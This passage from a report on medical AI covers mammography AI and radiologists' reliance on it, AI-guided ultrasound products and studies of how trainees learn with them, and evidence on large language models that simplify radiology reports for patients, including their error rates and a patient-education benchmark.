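MASAI's designers tried to use this bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. After the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms and concluded that the scores had not introduced a harmful bias. That evidence covers only errors in which a radiologist accepts a false flag. When a radiologist wrongly accepts a low score, the missed cancer shows up later as an interval cancer, so the final results are the better test, and they are reassuring within the trial's 20% limit. Lång and colleagues also warned that good results could eventually lead radiologists to rely too much on AI.

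### When a human check reduces risk

A second opinion is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose software misses 20 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working independently would find 80% of those, or 16. If the radiologist instead accepts three-quarters of the software's "normal" results without a proper look, that number falls to 4. In both cases, a radiologist nominally reads every image.

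In MASAI, human checking clearly worked on the mammograms the software rated most suspicious. The software flagged 655 as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls, equal to more than a third of the AI-supported group's total. Some of those 400 women may have had cancer, but most probably did not, since radiologists could study the image, examine a marked area and ask colleagues.

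The check is much harder to assess at the low end of the scale. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one in 5,000. The reading therefore had some value. But a radiologist who cleared every such mammogram without looking would be right almost every time, and a clinic's accuracy figures would hardly reveal it. The clinic could mix in old mammograms with known cancers to see whether its readers notice them, or count interval cancers, which takes about two years.

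When radiologists see the AI's result also matters. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in one part of ScreenTrustCAD read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This keeps their first opinions independent of the AI, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram, so screening programmes lose the saving that made AI attractive to them.

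## Ultrasound AI sold first for training and later for patient care

An ultrasound operator has to find the image by moving a probe over the skin, and a slight tilt can lose it, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram starts with a finished image. Several companies therefore sell AI that guides the operator in moving the probe. This guidance can help a student practise or a nurse examine a patient, and the company ThinkSono has developed a product for each purpose.

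### How the software guides a probe

Developers train the software on ultrasound images in which people have marked the anatomy. As the operator scans, the software labels structures in the live image, such as a vein or the liver. It also scores how close the view is to one a specialist could use. Some products give instructions for moving the probe, and some save a clip automatically once the score is high enough.

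The FDA authorized the first software of this kind, Caption Guidance, in 2020. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the main study, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The study did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis.

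### ThinkSono's two products

Both ThinkSono products concern deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The clot can break off and block an artery in the lungs. The operator presses the probe on the vein at the groin and behind the knee. A healthy vein flattens under the pressure, while a vein containing a clot does not.

ThinkSono's AI Training app went on sale in the United States on 23 April 2024. In the launch announcement, the company said the app would teach "any student or clinician" to perform this scan with a handheld probe from Butterfly Network, which had more than 145,000 users. ThinkSono said the app was only for training and was not a medical device. The announcement included no figures on the app's accuracy or how well people learned with it.

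Guidance is for patients with a suspected clot. According to the clearance summary published by the FDA (2026), it works as follows:

1. The app highlights the blood vessels and shows a health professional without ultrasound training where to place the probe.
2. The operator presses on the vein and records a clip. The app checks for common mistakes, such as letting the vein slip out of view, and may suggest another attempt.
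3. A qualified clinician elsewhere grades the image quality from 1 to 5. If the grade is at least 3, the clinician decides whether the vein flattened.
4. If the images are inadequate, the clinician can ask the operator to repeat part of the scan.

| | AI Training | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning to scan for leg-vein clots | Recording scans of patients for a clinician to read |
| Users | Students and clinicians | Doctors, nurses and medical assistants without ultrasound training |
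| Published evidence | None in the launch announcement | Trials with 1,691 patients at 24 sites |
| United States | On sale from April 2024 as a non-device | 510(k) clearance in July 2026 |
| Europe | No CE mark | Class IIb CE mark by April 2024 |

#### What the 87.1% measures

Operators in the Guidance trials had 60 to 90 minutes of training, and each patient also had a specialist's scan for comparison. ThinkSono pooled the American and overseas studies and found that 87.1% of examinations had adequate image quality (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 92.7%). The trials did not measure how much the AI contributed to this result, because they did not compare these operators with similar people scanning without the software.

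Sensitivity for clots was 92.9%. The summary gives two figures for specificity, 97.1% for "prioritization" and 57.8% for "triage", without defining either term. ThinkSono (2026) reported only the higher figure in its press release. The lower figure probably counts as positive everyone whose scan could not rule out a clot, and the higher figure only those who looked likely to have one.

If that reading is right, the lower figure matters more to a hospital hoping to do fewer specialist scans. Suppose 1,000 patients have the scan and 93 have a clot, the same proportion as in the trials. With guidance, 86 of the 93 would go on to further assessment, along with about 383 people who have no clot. About 530 patients would avoid a specialist scan, and seven of them would have a clot. The scan also covers a limited area, and *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis* notes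 that it can miss clots in the calf or pelvis.

#### Why the launch dates are hard to compare

In the United States, the training app went on sale almost 27 months before the FDA cleared Guidance. ThinkSono calls the two separate products, they work with different makes of probe, and it is not established that they use the same algorithms, so the gap does not directly measure how much device rules delay a product.

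The FDA's review also explains only a small part of the gap. The agency received the application on 2 February 2026, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K260338*, and cleared Guidance five and a half months later. American studies were already under way in April 2024. ThinkSono spent some of the time before the application producing evidence that the training app did not need, but the company's own priorities may also have contributed to the gap. At the end of July 2026, it was still preparing to sell Guidance in the United States.

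In Europe, the product for patient care came before the training app. Rani (2024) reported in *Clarius and ThinkSono launch AI-guided ultrasound system in Europe* on 8 April 2024 that Guidance had its CE mark and that ThinkSono would sell it in the UK, Germany and Greece. The training app followed two weeks later. By then, nurses without ultrasound training had used Guidance on 381 patients at 11 UK hospitals, in a study described in *Artificial intelligence guided imaging as a tool to fill gaps*.

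The clearance also does not cover diagnosis by AI. In bench tests, the algorithm produced a result on whether a vein flattened, but the app does not show that result to the operator. A clinician interprets every scan, so the FDA could compare Guidance with Caption Guidance, which also helps people capture images, though of the heart rather than the legs. Software that displayed "no clot" to the nurse would have a different intended use.

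### ScanLab in medical schools

Butterfly Network makes a training app, ScanLab, for its handheld probes. The app labels anatomy, shows an image-quality indicator and saves practice scans. The app-store listing for *Butterfly ScanLab* says it is for "educational purposes only" and "not for diagnostic use". The *Butterfly ScanLab Quick Card* carries a similar label but says the app will strengthen users' ability to acquire "diagnostic-quality images". The two statements are compatible, since the training is meant to prepare students for patients. But little besides the label separates a practice scan from a clinical one, because students practise with a probe that doctors also use in clinics.

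In 2024, Kansas City University became the first American medical school to base its bedside ultrasound course on ScanLab. Nearly 300 students enrolled that academic year, and the AI graded their scans. If a European school used such grades to assess students, the AI Act's duties for educational AI could apply from December 2027.

Kansas City University (2025) later gave every new student a probe and extended the training across all four years. It reported more than 7,000 reviewed scans and over 230 hours of staff time saved. These figures suggest the course is practical to run, but they don't show whether students learned to scan well.

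### Do learners scan better with AI?

ScanLab showed no immediate benefit in its most direct test. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) asked 14 novices and 10 more experienced trainee doctors to find the view between the liver and right kidney, where blood can collect after an injury. Each person scanned three volunteers with and without the app's labels and grades. Novices took a median of 85 seconds with the AI and 53 without it. All the essential structures were visible in 63% of the clips they made with the AI and 67% of those made without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

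The same team tested another company's device on a heart view in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*. Novices were again slower with AI, taking 136 seconds compared with 75 without it, and their images were no better. Experienced trainees found the correct plane in 60% of scans with AI and 37% without. The researchers suspect that beginners lack the hand skills to follow the software's guidance.

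These novices had only 20 minutes of teaching, which may explain why they did worse than the operators in the makers' studies. Hodson (2026) reports in *Peer-Reviewed Study* that students with four hours of training and a different AI system obtained adequate heart images in at least 95% of cases. AI may also help more with naming what is on the screen than with finding it. In *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in ultrasound-guided nerve blocks identified 88.8% of structures correctly with AI labels and 77.4% without.

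AI that helps a student during a scan may not teach skills that last after the software is switched off. In *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, Lau, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 66 medical students to an hour of heart-scanning practice with an AI device, a virtual-reality simulator or a human teacher. All the students then took a test without AI. Half of the AI group produced images good enough for a clinician to interpret, compared with 81.8% of those who had a teacher.

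Lau and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI training was "non-inferior", because their main measure was an image score out of 25. The AI group averaged 13.4 and the teacher's group 15.8, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five points, a generous allowance equal to a fifth of the scale. Three months later, pass rates had fallen to 19.0% in the AI group and 36.4% in the teacher's group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

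However, a private teacher is a demanding comparison. Many medical schools offer little ultrasound training, so some students would have no tutor without AI. AI may also encourage practice. Lenning and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which trainee doctors who practised with AI for two weeks later scanned better without it than the comparison group, but they had also practised more (a median of 5.5 attempts against 2).

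Learners' opinions are a poor guide to whether training worked. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound for teaching popliteal fossa sciatic*, taught 21 trainee anaesthetists to find a nerve behind the knee. Success rates did not differ significantly between trainees with and without AI, and those without it were slightly faster by the last five attempts. Yet the AI group rated their confidence at 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the others.

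### When the software teaches a wrong label

A scan of a classmate has no confirmed interpretation, unlike an old X-ray in a teaching file, so students working without a teacher have only the software's labels to go by. Those labels are usually right. *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* found that one commercial system identified the important structures in 93.5% of cases but failed to do so in the rest, about one case in 15.

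People can go on repeating an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute first reported this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which described experiments with an imaginary disease. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), they repeated the test with 243 people recruited online. Participants learned to classify pictures of cells by whether most of the cells were dark or light. Some then had help from an AI that always misclassified pictures in which 60% of the cells were dark.

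After the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of pictures of that type, compared with 6% for those who had never had AI help. Participants who had received a general warning about AI errors misclassified 15%, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups could have been due to chance. Warnings had a clearer effect in the paper's other two experiments.

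The participants were not medical students, and the task took about 13 minutes. Students also have textbooks and teachers to correct them. But the participants knew the right rule and could have checked each picture against it, whereas a beginner in ultrasound often can't tell that a label is wrong. A school could reduce the risk by having a teacher check a sample of labelled scans, though this would use up some of the staff time the software saves.

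### Practising on a real person

Ultrasound does not use X-rays, so a short practice scan carries little physical risk. The greater risk is that somebody treats it as a medical examination. A classmate whose scan gets a high score for image quality may take it as a sign of good health, although the score only measures how clear the picture is. Wang and colleagues had an experienced doctor scan their volunteers first and excluded anyone with abnormal anatomy, but a student practising at home is unlikely to have that safeguard.

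Students also learn on patients. *Can Medical Students Learn and Perform POCUS in the Pediatric Emergency Department?* cites a study in which second-year students scanned adults in an emergency department. Their scans led to a new diagnosis in 12.4% of cases and changed the initial treatment plan in 17.3%. Treating doctors agreed with 94.7% of the students' scans. A scan that can change a patient's treatment is part of that patient's care, even if the student is doing it to learn. A student who used a training-only app for such a scan would be using it clinically, and that label would not protect the patient.

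### Skill loss and dependence

A clinician who relies on AI may get worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomized, and changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

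A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
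|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their rate looked higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The doctors had not lost skill, but they had not clearly learned anything lasting from the AI either. The result for the less experienced group is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

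All these doctors could perform a colonoscopy before they used AI. A student who learns ultrasound with labels always on the screen may never learn to read the images without them, and neither study tested this. Medical schools can check by switching the software off during assessments, as Lau and colleagues did.

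## AI that explains radiology reports and images to patients

Researchers are testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a way to put radiology reports into plain words for patients. A patient who reads a report at home often has nobody to ask, because it can arrive before the doctor who ordered the scan has opened it. Mistakes may therefore be harder to catch than in teaching, where a teacher may later correct a student who learned a wrong label from an ultrasound app. A small change of wording can alter what a patient does next, though errors should otherwise matter less than in diagnostic software because a radiologist has already made the diagnosis.

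### Why patients read their reports first

The US 21st Century Cures Act requires healthcare organisations to release test results to patients immediately. Before that, clinicians could hold results back, for example under the 36-hour embargo that Allegretto describes in *Post Cures Act, outpatients access radiology reports faster*. Pollock and colleagues measured the Act's effect at one large American health system. According to Imaging Technology News, the median time between the radiologist finishing a report and the patient opening it fell from 47.3 hours to 8.9 hours. The share of reports that patients opened before the ordering clinician did rose from 18.5% to 44.0%.

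Hospitals have little freedom to delay releasing results to patients. A doctor can withhold a particular result if they reasonably believe that releasing it would endanger the patient. But a blanket delay to let doctors read routine results first does not qualify, according to the American College of Physicians' *Information Blocking Supplemental Material*. Texas and Kentucky allow a 72-hour delay for reports that are likely to show cancer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update*. Some doctors oppose even short delays. In the Radiological Society of North America's news article *Radiology and the 21st Century Cures Act*, Mezrich argues that patients can always choose to wait for their doctor before looking.

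Patients in the UK and the EU have a legal right to see their records, and UK patients can read their radiology reports on the NHS App (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*). Radiology reports can be hard for patients to understand because radiologists write them for other doctors. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that American reports need a 13th-grade reading level, roughly that of a first-year university student, while the average American adult reads at an eighth-grade level.

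### How a model rewrites a report

The hospital's software, or the patient, gives the model the text of the report and instructions about length, reading level and content. The model then rewrites the report, replacing or explaining the technical terms and usually putting the main finding first. It uses only the radiologist's text, not the image. As long as it keeps to the report's content, it makes no diagnosis of its own.

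Whether a model keeps to explaining the report depends largely on its instructions. Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4 for a summary of 100 to 175 words that began with an overall impression, defined any technical terms and neither played down nor exaggerated an abnormality. They also told the model to include next steps only if it was "highly confident" that they were appropriate for the patient. That instruction leaves the model to judge what a patient needs, which goes beyond explaining the report. Radiologists who checked the summaries thought some of the follow-up advice was unnecessary.

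Some tools do more than rewrite reports. RadGPT, described in Stanford HAI's *New Large Language Model Helps Patients Understand Their Radiology Reports* (2025), answers common patient questions about a report. RT Medical reports that a web application from Emory University in Atlanta combines a summary with clickable medical terms and a short explanatory video.

### When "cannot be excluded" disappears

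Radiologists often have to report that a scan leaves a question unresolved. The table shows an invented example and three plain-language versions of it.

| Version | Wording | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | Indeterminate 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Malignancy cannot be excluded. Repeat CT in three months. | Looks up "malignancy" |
| Faithful summary | You have a small spot in your right lung. This scan can't tell us whether it is harmless or an early cancer, so you need another scan in three months. | Books the scan |
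| Doubt removed | You have a small spot in your right lung. The scan did not show cancer. Another scan in three months is suggested. | May treat the scan as optional |
| Doubt exaggerated | You have a spot in your right lung that looks like cancer. You need another scan in three months. | Calls the doctor the same day |

A hurried reviewer could defend each sentence in the third version, since the scan did not prove cancer and the radiologist did suggest another scan. But together the two sentences will mislead the patient.

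Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule like this and 20 of the nodules are cancer. Suppose also that 90% of patients return for the second scan after reading the faithful summary, but only 70% after reading the one that omits the doubt. Then 18 of the 20 patients with cancer return in the first case and 14 in the other, so the missing phrase delays diagnosis for four people. The difference could shrink to almost nothing if the clinic books the scan itself and follows up with patients who miss it.

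The usual measure of plain language cannot detect this kind of error. Most studies use the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, "Cancer cannot be excluded" (four words, eight syllables) has a reading grade of 9.6, while "There is no cancer" (four words, five syllables) has a grade of 0.7. The second sentence scores as much easier to read, but it misstates the finding.

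Real summaries contain milder versions of the same problem. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, four neuroradiologists each rated all 30 summaries. In 18% of the 120 ratings, they judged that the summary underplayed a significant finding, and in 12% that it overplayed a minor one. The underplayed findings included blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots. One summary described a brain volume at the 6th percentile as "a bit below average". The radiologists found no invented findings, so every summary would have passed a check that looked only for those.

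### A trial with cancer patients

In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT*, Prucker and colleagues (2025) tested simplified reports on people reading about their own disease. They enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having routine CT scans to check its progress. Half received the standard report, and the other half received a version that was simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and that a radiologist had to review.

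The simplified reports cut the median reading time from 7 minutes to 2 and the reading level from grade 13.7 to 8.9. Patients who received them also said they understood the report better, found it more useful and needed less mental effort to read it. The adjusted odds ratio for understanding was 13.3. If half the patients with a standard report gave a favourable answer, that ratio would correspond to about 93% of those with a simplified one.

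That effect is large, but the trial's design probably exaggerates it. The researchers alternated patients between the groups rather than randomizing them, so staff could predict who would get which report. The trial was also open-label, meaning that nobody concealed the type of report from the patients. Patients also rated their own understanding, which does not show whether they understood correctly.

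Radiologists found these errors in the 100 simplified reports:

| Type of error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Between four and eight of the 100 reports therefore had a severe factual error or omission, depending on how many had both. The benefits came from a process that included a radiologist, so they do not apply to a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot without one. In The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible* (2025), the researchers advise patients against doing that. Felix Busch, the study's corresponding author, told ecancer in *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* that hospitals could conceivably offer simplified reports alongside the specialist's version.

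### The pooled evidence

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies published between 2022 and 2025, in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed 12,922 simplified reports. Almost all the studies used OpenAI's GPT models.

| Measure | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| Lay readers' understanding, original reports | 2.16 out of 5 |
| Lay readers' understanding, simplified reports | 4.04 out of 5 |
| Clinicians' rating for accuracy | 4.45 out of 5 |
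| Clinicians' rating for completeness | 4.53 out of 5 |
| Clinicians' rating for suitability to release | 3.93 out of 5 |
| Clinicians' agreement that no harm was likely | 3.79 out of 5 |
| Reports with any error | 7.2% |
| Reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% |

Clinicians were more willing to call the summaries accurate than to release them. These judgements are compatible because a mostly accurate summary can still contain a dangerous error.

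The 0.9% figure comes from only two studies, which found 38 clinically significant errors in 4,037 reports. Prucker and colleagues found severe errors several times as often. Their trial, which is not among the 38 studies, used long cancer reports, which contain many findings that a model could get wrong, and the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. The choice of model could also matter. *Open-Weight LLMs in Radiology Reporting* describes a comparison in which models that hospitals can run on their own computers matched closed commercial models on readability but differed from them in safety-related errors. A hospital could not safely assume a 1% error rate without testing its own model on its own reports.

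None of the review's 38 studies followed patients who used a model on their own reports or evaluated simplified reports in routine care, the situation that matters most. Understanding was again mostly self-reported. Patients in the studies tended to be younger and better educated than average, although people who struggle with English may have more to gain. Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a separate study of 500 reports on brain and spine scans, in which evaluators who did not know the source of each translation found no significant difference between the AI's Spanish translations and those of human experts.

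Patients' preference for an AI-written report does not show that the report is accurate. Magni and colleagues showed 314 patients at two centres in Milan pairs of breast-imaging reports without telling them which came from ChatGPT. Patients preferred the AI version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. Twenty doctors assessed the same AI texts and rated them less than "correct" in 28% of their ratings and potentially misleading in 10.5%. Patients saw only the two texts, so they could not have known about these problems. The researchers generated the AI texts in February 2024 with a 50-word limit, so a newer model with more space might do better.

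In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 100 adults in a German hospital's waiting area either a conventional version of an invented brain-scan report or an AI-simplified version that two radiologists had checked. Concealing the AI's role in such a comparison removes one source of bias, because some readers distrust anything a machine has written. Readers scored the simplified version 4.0 out of 5 for tone and trust, compared with 2.8 for the conventional one. The researchers did not test whether readers had understood the simplified text.

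### Newer models and anxiety

Recent studies disagree about whether clearer reports reassure patients or frighten them. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 803 people recruited online to read one brain-scan report, either the original or a version rewritten by ChatGPT 5.2. Readers of the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on a comprehension quiz, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. The two groups' anxiety scores were practically the same, at 3.24 and 3.23.

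The gain in understanding is much smaller than the gains in patients' self-ratings elsewhere. One reason is that more than 80% of the participants had a university degree, so there was little room for improvement. Another may be that quiz scores are harder to raise than self-ratings.

People who understood the report better also tended to be more anxious, which the researchers call a "paradox of clarity". They suggest that medical jargon may protect some patients from worry. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in understanding accounted for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety, and people who read carefully may simply worry more. In the randomized comparison, which is a better test, the simplified report did not raise anxiety. However, it barely improved understanding either, so the comparison could not have revealed much of an effect of understanding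 on anxiety.

RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey by Serna and colleagues in which 1,815 American adults read three lung-cancer screening reports: one that was clear, one with complicated findings unrelated to cancer, and one that was highly suspicious for cancer. Participants read each original report and then a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked. Comprehension improved and anxiety fell for all three reports. But everyone read the summary second, so some of the improvement could have come from reading about the same result twice.

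In *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results*, more participants said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day after they read an AI summary. Waiting saves time when a finding is harmless but could be a concern when it is suspicious, although the shift toward waiting was smaller for suspicious findings. Some participants still misidentified the next step in reports that required action, even after reading a summary that a radiologist had approved.

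Neither study involved people reading about their own bodies. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) did include a clinical stage with 800 patients, and reported better comprehension and less anxiety with simplified reports. It also found that the models' output was inconsistent and left out anatomical details. Together, the studies give no good evidence that plain wording makes patients more anxious and some evidence that it calms them, though that is a benefit only if the summary is right.

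### Explaining the picture

A patient who reads about "a spot in the right lung" may want to see it. Pointing it out is a harder task for AI than rewriting text, because the model has to connect the radiologist's words to the correct part of the correct image. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction*, built a test of this ability called MedImageEdu. It has 150 cases, of which 100 come from published teaching files and 50 from two collections of chest X-rays. Each case runs as a conversation:

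1. The model under test plays the doctor. It receives the report and its images, and plans what to explain.
2. A second AI plays the patient. It has a hidden profile that sets its education, its health literacy and whether it is angry, anxious or confused.
3. The patient asks questions, some of which need a picture, such as where the lesion is or what has changed since the last scan.
4. The doctor model can send instructions to a drawing tool, which marks the image or makes a simple sketch. The model then explains the result in plain words.
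5. The doctor model checks that the patient has understood, and should refuse to give a new diagnosis or treatment advice.

An AI judge scores the conversation on how well the model ran the consultation, on safety and scope, and on language. Safety and scope covers whether the model keeps to the report, refuses to give unsupported advice and limits itself to education. The judge also scores the drawing instructions and the final answer that combines image and text.

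Yao and colleagues tested 13 models: three from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, four sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and two from MedGemma, a family of medical models. The table shows scores, from 0 to 1, for the best model in each family and the weakest model overall.

| Model | Consultation | Safety and scope | Language | Drawing | Image and text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
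| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

All 13 models scored lower on safety and scope than on the other two conversation measures. The scores are points on a scale, so 0.65 does not mean that 65% of answers were safe. The pattern still matters for patient education, because a model that starts giving advice or a diagnosis is no longer explaining the report.

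Four of the smaller models did even worse at drawing than at safety. The weakest, InternVL3.5-2B, scored 0.63 for its final answers but only 0.09 for its drawing instructions, so it could write a passable explanation for a badly chosen picture. Common failures were choosing the wrong images, marking the wrong region, and writing text that did not match the marks. Patients have no way to tell when an arrow beside a confident explanation points at healthy tissue.

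The models did worst with angry patients, averaging 2.56 on the judge's five-point scale, compared with about 3.2 for anxious or confused patients. Low education and low health literacy caused no extra difficulty on average. This suggests that current models can simplify well enough but have trouble keeping a calm tone and staying within limits when someone presses them, as a frightened patient waiting for a doctor's call might.

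To check the AI judge, Yao and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare pairs of answers in 50 cases. The radiologists agreed with each other 85.1% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 79.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 between the radiologists and 0.58 between the judge and the radiologists. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two answers is better, but the comparison does not establish what score would make a model safe enough for patients.

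The patients were also simulated, and GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested, is now a generation old. Its successors may well score higher. Safety is probably the first thing to check in them, because GPT-5.1 had nearly mastered the drawing task but scored much lower on safety.

### Dental X-rays

Dentists can explain images more easily because they can show a patient the X-ray during the appointment, point to a suspected cavity and answer questions. Software that highlights the cavity could help the patient see it, and a dentist who disagrees with the highlight can correct it immediately. But dentists also have an interest in patients accepting treatment, and highlighting a doubtful cavity could persuade a patient to accept it as well as explain the X-ray.

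Research on explanations for dental patients has looked at how the explanations are worded. The review by Alabed and colleagues includes one dental study, *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* (2025), by Stephan and colleagues. Lay people rated simplified German versions of 100 dental X-ray reports. AI had also generated the original reports, so an error in an original could be repeated in more fluent language in the patient's version.

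That study does not establish whether companies sold dental software for talking to patients before they had clearance for detecting disease. US law makes this difficult, because software that marks decay on a patient's own X-ray counts as image analysis even if its maker calls it a communication aid. Dental software is not evidence that software for patient communication reaches the market first without firm launch and clearance dates for the same product.

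### Should a clinician check every explanation?

Most researchers in this field want a clinician to check each summary before a patient sees it. But checking takes time, and patients who get no summary have only the original report. A study by Sunshine and colleagues allows a rough comparison between unedited summaries and original reports. Four volunteers read 30 original reports and then their unedited summaries, and wrote down what they thought was the main point of each. Their answers matched the radiologist's in 60% of cases after reading the original and 74% after reading the summary.

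Suppose a hospital issues 100,000 reports a year, and clinically significant errors occur at the pooled rate of 0.9%. A radiologist needs two minutes to check a summary and catches 80% of these errors.

| | No summary | Unchecked summary | Checked summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who miss the main point | 40,000 | 26,000 | About 26,000 |
| Summaries with a clinically significant error | 0 | 900 | 180 |
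| Radiologists' time | 0 hours | 0 hours | 3,300 hours |

On these numbers, unchecked summaries would help 14,000 more patients understand the main point and give 900 a seriously flawed account. Checking would remove 720 of the flawed summaries and take about two full-time radiologists. If severe errors were as common as Prucker and colleagues found, patients would receive 4,000 to 8,000 flawed summaries without a check and 800 to 1,600 with one, and checking would be a much better use of the same two radiologists' time.

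Counting patients this way favours releasing summaries unchecked, but it gives every misunderstanding the same weight. Patients baffled by a report usually know it and ask, while those who have read a smooth but misleading summary may not. The volunteers felt confident they had understood in 26% of cases after the original report and in 98% after the summary. Since only 74% of their answers matched the radiologist's, in roughly a quarter of cases they were confident but had taken away a different main point. Their confidence rose far more than their understanding, although some of those differences were probably harmless and four people are a very small sample.

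Radiologists who check AI summaries also have to compare them with the original reports, because omissions are harder to notice than sentences that should not be there. Omissions were the most common error in the trial by Prucker and colleagues, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell that a phrase such as "cannot be excluded" has been lost. In the Emory study, in which 100 outpatients used a system built on GPT-5, radiologists removed an average of 25 words from each summary and added 0.13, according to RT Medical. The summaries may have been complete but wordy, or the radiologists may have missed omissions. Radiologists who check dozens of fluent summaries a day may also start to skim, as readers of mammograms can when the software is usually right.

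It is also unclear who should check the summaries. Alabed and colleagues note that radiologists are best placed to judge technical accuracy, while the doctor who ordered the scan knows what the result means for the patient. They also doubt that most radiology departments could take on the extra work. In the health system that Pollock and colleagues studied, patients opened the median report within nine hours, so a checked summary that arrived the next day would come too late for many of them, and some would already have asked a chatbot without involving a clinician.

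In the Emory study, 54% of patients said they would be somewhat or very comfortable with summaries that no clinician had edited. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, two-thirds of responses favoured having both the original report and the summary. Showing both requires no extra work and lets a doctor or relative spot a discrepancy, but patients who need the summary are unlikely to be able to check it reliably against the original themselves.

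Radiologists could save time by checking only the summaries of reports that contain a suspicious finding, an expression of doubt or a recommendation for follow-up. If that were a third of all reports, the hospital in the example would need about 1,100 hours of radiologists' time a year instead of 3,300. Software could find many of these reports by searching for the relevant phrases, and could hold back any summary that omitted a recommended scan. The remaining patients would get unchecked summaries of largely normal scans. The most likely error in these is probably making a harmless finding sound important, as summaries in Sunshine's study did with kidney cysts and mild sinus disease.

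## General chatbots asked about symptoms and scans

Patients can paste a radiology report into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, upload the scan, and ask whether the finding is dangerous, without waiting for the hospital to explain it. They can also describe a symptom and ask whether they need a doctor at all. In that case, there may be no radiologist's diagnosis to rely on instead, and a clinician may never learn of the chatbot's answer.

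### How chatbots came to give health advice without authorization

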